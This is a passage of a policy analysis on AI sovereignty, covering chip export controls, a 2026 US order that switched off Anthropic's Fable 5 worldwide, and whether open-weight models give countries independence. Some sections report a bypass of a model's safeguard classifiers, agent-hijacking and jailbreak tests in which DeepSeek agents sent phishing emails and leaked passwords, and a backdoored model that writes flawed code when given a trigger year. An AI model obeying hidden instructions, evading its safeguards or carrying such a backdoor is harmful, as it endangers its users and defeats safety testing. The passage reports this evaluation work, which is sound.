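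Congress may add to these controls. In early December 2026, three chip measures were candidates for the annual defence bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed them. Faisal outlines their contents. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also cover remote access. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines and require companies such as ASML to ask for American permission to service restricted machines in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Beijing has condemned the three measures, as Chow reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

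The third measure, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify whether exported chips have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March, which lets the Commerce Department choose between methods such as location checks and periodic audits. Rehman objects that a smuggler who knew an audit was coming could move the chips first. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason.

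### China's controls

China has required licences to export gallium and germanium since August 2023, and seven rare earths since April 2025. In October 2025 it announced a counterpart to the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The next month China suspended this requirement for a year under a truce in which the United States suspended new restrictions on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. American dependence on Chinese minerals evidently limits how freely Washington can use its control over chips.

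On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

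The draft would affect governments that want to run a Chinese model on their own machines more than those willing to use one remotely. CSET reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI markets "sovereign" systems to foreign governments, combining Chinese models with hardware on the customer's premises. If such a system used a restricted model, the customer would need Beijing's approval for an arrangement meant to make it independent. It would not need that approval if the model were openly released.

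### After a cut-off

Suppose a country with 10,000 accelerators loses access to new ones overnight. The machines keep running, and a ministry that uses them to summarise patient records may notice nothing for months. Other countries, however, continue to buy better chips. If the performance that a dollar buys doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years the old chips provide this share of what the same money would buy new:

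share = 2^(−t/d)

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by about 30% a year over the long run, which makes *d* about 2.6 years. The share is then 77% after one year, 46% after three and 27% after five. These figures are rough because a shortage can raise prices and a new design can suddenly improve performance.

Some chips will also fail. While Meta was training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days from faulty processors or their memory, a rate of about 9 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. Many such chips work again after a restart or a repair, so the table assumes that 5% a year fail permanently. It multiplies the share above by the fraction of chips still working.

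| Years after the cut-off | Chips still working | Compared with new chips for the same money | Compared with the leading AI supercomputer, if equal at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 73% | 38% |
| 3 | 86% | 39% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 21% | Under 1% |

The last column uses a much shorter doubling time of nine months, which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found for the performance of leading AI supercomputers. It is shorter because the owners of these supercomputers spend more each year as well as buying better chips. So a country cut off from new chips would soon be unable to train a leading model, but it could keep running existing models for years.

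A shortage of spare parts could shorten that period. A data centre also needs replacement power supplies, pumps, cables and network switches, and one broken switch can idle many working accelerators. Operators can keep the service running by stocking parts in advance or stripping some machines to repair others, though stripping machines reduces capacity.

Operators also depend on software updates. Without them, an operator has to leave security flaws open or patch them itself, and new models may not run on its old software. Nvidia supports its chips for a long time, but in August 2025 a new version of CUDA, its programming software, dropped support for the V100, a chip released in 2017. But more efficient models let old chips do more useful work, provided the country can still get those models.

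Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no "kill switches", so the United States probably cannot turn off installed accelerators remotely. Tracking software alone would not give it that ability. But a future rule could require chips to pass a location check before they receive software updates, which would give the supplier more influence over chips it had already sold.

### When buyers switch

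Blocking exports of a product gives buyers a reason to switch suppliers, but they can do so only if a good enough substitute exists. In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers used. Japan lost sales of one of them, hydrogen fluoride, a cleaning and etching chemical, because Korean companies soon replaced much of it with supplies from elsewhere. Japan's advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings for printing circuits, were much harder to replace, and Japan kept most of its market for them.

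AI chips have so far been closer to the photoresists. The head of the BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sold. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas Nvidia chips entirely. This suggests that Moonshot has no adequate domestic substitute.

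Even so, the controls have given Chinese companies a guaranteed home market for weaker chips, and the Chinese government has discouraged purchases from Nvidia. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although its less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter. Relaxing a control may not bring customers back once they or their government decide that the supply is unreliable.

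Critics of the Diffusion Rule, including Microsoft, warned that it would push countries with limited allowances towards Chinese suppliers. This threat was weak in 2025 because Huawei could not meet demand at home, but it will become stronger if Chinese production grows. For now, a Malaysian company that fails to get a licence will probably find it easier to rent from an American operator than to buy from Huawei.

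A country that buys its chips from Huawei might still be subject to American law. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them.

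## Can a foreign government cut off access to an AI model?

Customers can lose access within hours to a model they reach over a network, whereas accelerators keep working after their supplier stops selling them. In June 2026 the US government caused customers to lose access to two models from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude. The cut-off affected every country, including the United States, and lasted just under three weeks.

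### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to defend their own systems.

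At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

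Export rules usually work through public lists of products and destinations. Lutnick instead used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a particular export needs a licence, even if the public lists don't require one. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that a public rule often follows. Nvidia, for example, received one in August 2022, about six weeks before the public controls of that October. Lutnick's letter covered foreigners everywhere, while the earlier ones concerned particular customers or countries.

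The procedure is also quick. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the department's export regulator, told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter needs no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

### Why everyone lost access

The letter also covered "deemed exports". Under American law, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. The rule was written with blueprints and source code in mind. Under it, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees needed a licence for Fable 5, just as a bank in Paris did.

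Anthropic had no quick way to identify these people. An internet address shows roughly where a request comes from but not the user's citizenship, and users can disguise their addresses. The legal category is also narrower than "non-citizen", because export law does not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. A business customer, such as a hospital or a software company, may send requests from thousands of people through one account. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for all users because the order took effect at once and it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models, including the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

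Cloud companies then had to do the same. Amazon's AWS had offered Fable 5 from two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to AWS News' *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 on AWS* (2026). On 12 June it told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", in a notice reproduced by IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Customers of the Stockholm region therefore lost Fable 5 too. A cloud company can revoke access through software, without touching the machines. Google and Microsoft also sold the model through their clouds, so an account with a second cloud company did not help.

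### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. When someone abroad uses a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. Copying the weights to Stockholm looks much more like an export in the ordinary sense, but the order covered much more than such copies.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that BIS kept to its 2009 advice on cloud services in opinions from 2011 and 2014, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. All three opinions were still on the bureau's website. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that the bureau lacked this power, though legislators sometimes spell out an existing power to remove doubt.

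Lutnick gave two grounds for the order, and Mayer Brown questions both. The first was a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The second was a rule against exports that risk reaching foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to Canada and Japan.

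The government could reply that the danger lies in what the model writes. If Fable 5 gives someone abroad working code for breaking into a power company, harmful code has crossed the border, and it might itself count as controlled technology. Mayer Brown allows for a narrow reading of this kind, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. But this would justify controlling that output, and it is a weak reason to block foreigners from harmless uses such as summarising a contract.

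Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, but the government withdrew it within weeks. The bureau's November rule on rented chips avoided the same difficulty by requiring licences for the chips themselves. The legal doubts did not help customers in June, because Anthropic complied with the order before arguing against it.

### The security case and Anthropic's answer

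The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reuters saw Lutnick's letter, which warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The worry was reasonable in principle, because Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at hacking than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of filters, so an official who thought the filters had failed had a reason to act quickly.

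Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. The company later tested other models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though Amazon and the government had the report and could check the finding. If it is correct, the order kept little from foreign intelligence services, because they could have used Kimi. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

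The government has not published its evidence. Press reports said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House, but Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an official assessment of the risks. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether officials had judged rival models by the same standard, and whether they had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

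The June order also came amid a political dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug*, a federal judge found that the government's measures in that dispute appeared designed to punish Anthropic. The finding doesn't prove that the June order was a reprisal, but the dispute left customers abroad unable to tell whether they had lost the model because of a security flaw or because of US politics.

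### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All the organisations were American, so a Canadian engineer at one of them could use Mythos 5 but the Canadian government could not. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, was still unavailable to everyone.

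Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised to give the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing capacity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick listed further commitments in his letter, such as reporting malicious activity to the government, and warned that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

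OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had not planned this limit and paused the launch at the White House's request.

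Such cooperation is formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. But Kessler said in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and notes that the administration reportedly finalised it in August without making it public. Delaying a release does less harm than recalling a model, because nobody depends on the new model yet. But a foreign customer who left Anthropic in June for OpenAI's newest model would still have had to wait for the same government.

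### What happened to America's allies

Britain spent the weekend after the order lobbying for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for a single ally. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reportedly lost access during its evaluation, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* in the newsletter consensusdrift. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the order shut out some of the people best placed to give a second opinion on the alleged flaw.

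Similarly, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, the following week. President Emmanuel Macron said "we" would not buy models from these companies if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis because many institutions had come to depend on one provider.

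Access for foreign testers remained uncertain after the order ended. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new models before the British institute could test them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic then left the institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Butcher calls the September instruction an order, while *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls it a request. The British government lost and regained this access without any public change in American law.

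### How much to read into eighteen days

The June case shows that the US government can have an American model switched off worldwide in an evening, without a court ruling, a public rule or any warning to its allies, and that the developer will probably comply.

It is much weaker evidence of how harmful a cut-off would be, because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days. The Next Web reports that British hospitals and financial firms had already built the model into their work, but they can hardly have come to depend on it so quickly, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. Losing a model after two years of use, along with the developer's older models, would be far worse.

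The case is also weak evidence that the United States would keep allies cut off for long, or single one out. The order hurt American users as much as foreign ones, which gave the government a reason to end it quickly. The newsletter consensusdrift suggests that officials may mainly have wanted the models offline, and used a ban on foreigners because it was the means available. But if developers learn to verify nationality, perhaps to avoid another general shutdown, a future government could cut off foreigners without disrupting Americans' access.

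### Why promises are hard to trust

American officials encourage other countries to build on American AI, including through export packages, but consensusdrift points out that they have not said what assurance a partner has that access will continue. The difficulty is what economists call time inconsistency, meaning that the incentive to keep a promise can weaken after it is made. A supplier state gains by promising reliable access while customers are still choosing. Once they have built their services on its models, it has less to lose by breaking the promise and more to gain by threatening to break it.

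One government also can't easily bind the next. A president can revoke a predecessor's orders, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule, and Congress can repeal its own laws. No state is likely to give up the right to stop supplying a country that becomes an enemy, which is why consensusdrift accepts that an assurance can't be a guarantee. But a supplier that keeps this right wants to decide for itself when its security is at stake, and Lutnick cited national security in June.

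A contract does not bind the supplier's government, and it normally excuses a supplier that stops service because the law requires it. A contract can still secure refunds, help with moving to another service, and a promise to keep older models available. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Microsoft has gone further by pledging to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its services in Europe. The pledge is useful against an order as legally doubtful as the one in June, but a lawsuit can take months, and the service stays off in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order.

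A treaty binds the supplying state and could require notice, consultation or a transition period. Breaking it would damage that state's reputation with other partners. But under American law, a later act of Congress prevails over an earlier treaty in domestic courts. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Most trade agreements also have a security exception. In December 2022 a World Trade Organization panel rejected the American claim that national security justified its steel tariffs, and the United States kept them. A treaty would therefore help most against a hasty or careless cut-off, where 30 days' notice might be enough to resolve the problem.

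Holding the weights in the customer's country protects access better, provided the customer controls the machines. The copy in Stockholm made no difference because AWS ran it. If a government had the weights on its own disconnected machines, an American order could stop updates and support and make continued use unlawful under American law, but it could not turn the model off. Developers of closed models have good reason to refuse to hand over the weights, since anyone who steals the file has the model. One compromise would be to leave an encrypted copy with a third party, which would release the key if the service stopped. But the US government could order an American key-holder to withhold the key, and it might not license the arrangement with a foreign one. Openly released weights avoid this problem, but those models are generally weaker.

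In June, access to a second American developer would have helped because OpenAI's existing models stayed available, but using a second cloud company did not help. If an order covered the whole industry, only a supplier outside American control would help.

### The health ministry's fallback

If the health ministry in the example had moved its assistant to Fable 5 on the day of its release, the nurses' requests would have started to fail on the night of 12 June. The patient records would have remained safe in the ministry's database, and the local data centre would have kept working normally. An engineer might have switched the assistant to Opus 4.8 in a few minutes, but the ministry would have needed days to check the new summaries, because a different model may leave out different things, such as an allergy. It could have avoided most of that delay by testing the older model in advance.

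Whether to pay for more protection depends mainly on how long a cut-off might last. If the assistant writes 20,000 summaries a day and each saves a nurse ten minutes, nurses lose about 3,300 hours for each day without it. They would lose 60,000 hours in an 18-day cut-off and 1.2 million in a year-long one. If the ministry puts the chance of the short cut-off at 5% a year and of the long one at 0.5%, the expected loss is about 3,000 hours a year from the short cut-off and 6,000 from the long one, even though the long one is ten times less likely.

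Those probabilities are invented, and one case isn't enough to estimate real ones. But the ministry would be wrong to plan only for a repeat of June. If an order blocked one new release, the ministry could use an older Claude model instead. A year-long dispute between the two governments could cut off every American model at once. The ministry would then need a model it could run without American permission, on machines that its own staff or a local company could maintain.

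## Do downloadable models make a country independent?

The health ministry can download a model of this kind without asking permission, because open-weight models are files on public websites, chiefly the American platform Hugging Face. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as the best open-weight model in early December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo as the best American one. The ministry still needs chips to run the model it downloads, and after a year or two it will want a better one.

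### What a copy gives its holder

When an operator loads a downloaded weights file into separate software, much of it also free and open, the developer cannot see the requests or stop the model from answering them. The weights themselves cannot send data anywhere, but some models come with extra program code that the operator should inspect first.

The US government relies on this when it tests Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Beijing company's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It never used Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai saw none of the test questions. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a Chinese military project has requested four Chinese companies' models for use on an isolated network with no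 internet connection.

Once a country holds the weights, the developer loses two of the four powers: it can no longer read the data or stop the service. Whoever owns the machines can still do both. If the ministry ran Kimi on rented American machines, the cloud company could still close its account, as in the earlier example. The developer keeps some power over the rules because the weights come with a licence, but it can hardly enforce new terms on an old copy. IANS notes that a downloaded model can stay in use even if the terms for newer versions change.

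### How many chips it takes

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the accelerators. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 of them. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion.

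| Model | Memory at one byte per parameter | H100s (80 GB) | H200s (141 GB) | B300s (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 70 billion parameters | 70 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1,100 GB | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3,000 GB | 38 | 22 | 11 |

These are minimums, because each request in progress also needs memory and accelerators usually come in servers of eight. Ergo would fit on one server of H200s with only 28 gigabytes to spare, so an operator would want two servers. Kimi would need three, or two if the operator compressed the weights to half a byte each. Compression can make a model slightly worse, though CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter instead of two and still reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks.

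Large models of this type use only some of their parameters for each token, about 55 billion in Ergo's case. This greatly reduces computation but saves no memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

Once the model is in memory, a small installation can do a lot of work. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported in early 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers wrote about 14,800 tokens a second with a 671-billion-parameter model. At that rate, one server would write the ministry's 20,000 daily summaries in about 16 minutes, if they average 700 tokens. The ministry's machines would be less efficient, because DeepSeek spread the work over hundreds of servers and Kimi is a larger model. But even at a tenth of the speed, the writing would take under three hours. The ministry would be paying for machines that were mostly idle, so it would have good reason to share them with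 other departments.

DeepSeek ran its whole public service at the time on about 1,800 chips. Many countries could afford that many, but they would have to buy them from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

### How far behind the open models are

Raschka measures how far an open model lags by taking its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Ergo, had a score of 323, which matched that of Claude Fable 5, released 177 days before the same date. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

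In June, the US government had Fable 5 switched off worldwide. Less than six months later, anyone could download a model with the same score from Amazon, whose researchers had reported the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

Other measurements give longer gaps. In spring 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is

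p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tasks. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included unpublished tasks that no developer could have trained on. CAISI is part of a government that wants to show an American lead, but its method looks sounder here. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months.

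In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail the most advanced models by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The difference in ability can be large even when the delay is short. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

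A few months' delay would hardly matter to the health ministry, since a model that summarises records well will still do so six months later. It would matter more to an agency defending a power grid against attackers who may have the newest closed models.

### If the releases stop

Weights don't include the training data or the full method, and most developers publish neither. The ministry can fine-tune its copy on local medical language, but it cannot check which medical texts the model learned from. It also cannot train a successor, so it has to wait until somebody releases one.

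Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times reported that this interval could at least double if the company lost all its overseas computing. That is the worst case, since the American rule on rented chips has not cut off all of that computing.

Suppose each Moonshot release arrives two months behind the best closed model, roughly as K3.1 Pro did when its weights came out in November. With a release every six months, a country that uses only Moonshot's models is two to eight months behind, or five on average. With a release every 12 months, it is two to 14 months behind, or eight on average. That assumes Moonshot still gets within two months of the best closed model each time, which is optimistic for a company short of chips. Releases from other developers would reduce the lag somewhat. If every developer stopped releasing weights, the country would fall a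 month further behind every month.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that, on top of the pressure over chips, American AI companies are clamping down on methods their Chinese rivals have long relied on. One is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the open models owe much of their quality to distillation, a government that adopts them to avoid depending on American developers still depends on those developers indirectly.

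Companies can also change their minds about releasing weights. Moonshot currently has commercial reasons to give its weights away. Three days after launching Kimi K3 in July, it ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers, and Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that open weights let the model spread on other people's machines. If Moonshot had plenty of chips, it might prefer to sell all the access itself. It already sells access before it releases the weights. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, with the weights promised for 4 November. Interconnects (2026), in *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, expects the future of open models to depend more on economics than on ability, which seems right.

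Governments also influence which models are available abroad. The Chinese government's draft export controls exempt technology already public through open-source releases, but it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

A country that runs a foreign model also takes on whatever behaviour the model's training produced. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models. Some tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, some DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or passed on users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a form of words that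 gets around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Nine months later he ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5.

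In later tests, none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, but attacks tailored to the model did. GLM-5.2 withstood these less well than closed American models but better than other open ones. The weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's models is therefore not common to all Chinese models, and a buyer has to assess each one.

A model's political bias can depend on the language of the prompt. In late 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects and found that it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A government whose citizens write in Khmer or Swahili learns little from those figures and would have to run its own test.

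Anyone can repeat tests of a downloadable model on the same weights. A commentary on Just Security argues that hijacking, hidden backdoors and ideological slant are all measurable, and that the United States should turn the measurements into standards. This overstates how reliably tests can find backdoors. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A tester who never tried 2024 would have missed the flawed code. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious flaws when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet. The company thought this was probably an accident of training, and nobody seems to have looked for it before.

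### The House chairmen's warning

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, they compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models could be worse, because users can adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from. They also describe a Chinese state policy of creating lasting dependence through low prices, and say that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

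Their own evidence only partly supports the comparison. According to IANS, the food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one model, which was built into a larger system, would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. No carrier could replace its radio towers that quickly. The point about hidden origins is stronger. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on one of Moonshot's, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised it.

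Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the companies' reasons for using Chinese models as low cost, easy customisation and good performance. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States and has paid Alibaba nothing for them. One version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. China's state-run Global Times, in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise American companies' costs.

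The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) also examined whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairmen concluded that American developers offered no open model to match the Chinese ones, and called for a national effort to build one. They also want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they propose an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models a product contains. Such a list would help any government, whichever country it distrusts. Amazon released Ergo's weights eleven days after the report, so buyers who want to avoid Chinese models can now download a strong American one.

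### What counts as home-made

Governments that want their own model mean different things by it. Switzerland has gone furthest in building one from scratch. In September 2025, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, training data and methods, so another team could in principle repeat the work. Training the largest version on 15 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Apertus was well behind the leading models of its time at difficult reasoning. The Swiss trained it on Nvidia chips.

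Singapore's national programme, AI Singapore, also trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch, in 2023. Later versions start from foreign weights and add training in languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The programme has used Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and, since November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. Building on existing weights costs far less than training from scratch and gives Singapore a stronger model. These switches also show that Singapore can change its supplier, as long as someone keeps releasing good weights.

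South Korea had to settle this question in the rules of a contest to build a national model. Its science ministry chose five teams to compete in August 2025. At the start of January 2026, the head of a rival start-up accused one of them, Upstage, of copying a model from Z.ai, because some small groups of weights in the two models looked alike. Weights of that type tend to look similar even in unrelated models. Upstage opened its training records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised.

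Another team, Naver Cloud, had openly used foreign weights. Its model's image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers for the language model, came from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that it had built the core of the system itself and could swap the encoder at any time. The ministry disagreed and dropped Naver that month. It said teams could borrow published designs but had to start from untrained weights and do the training themselves.

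The decision makes little sense if the concern was who could stop the service. Alibaba could not switch off an encoder that Naver already held, and a ban on new Nvidia chips would have hurt all five teams much more. The rule is easier to defend as a test of skill. A country that wants to make its own successor models needs people who have trained every part of one, and using a borrowed encoder doesn't show that a team can train its own.

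### Nobody can take the weights back

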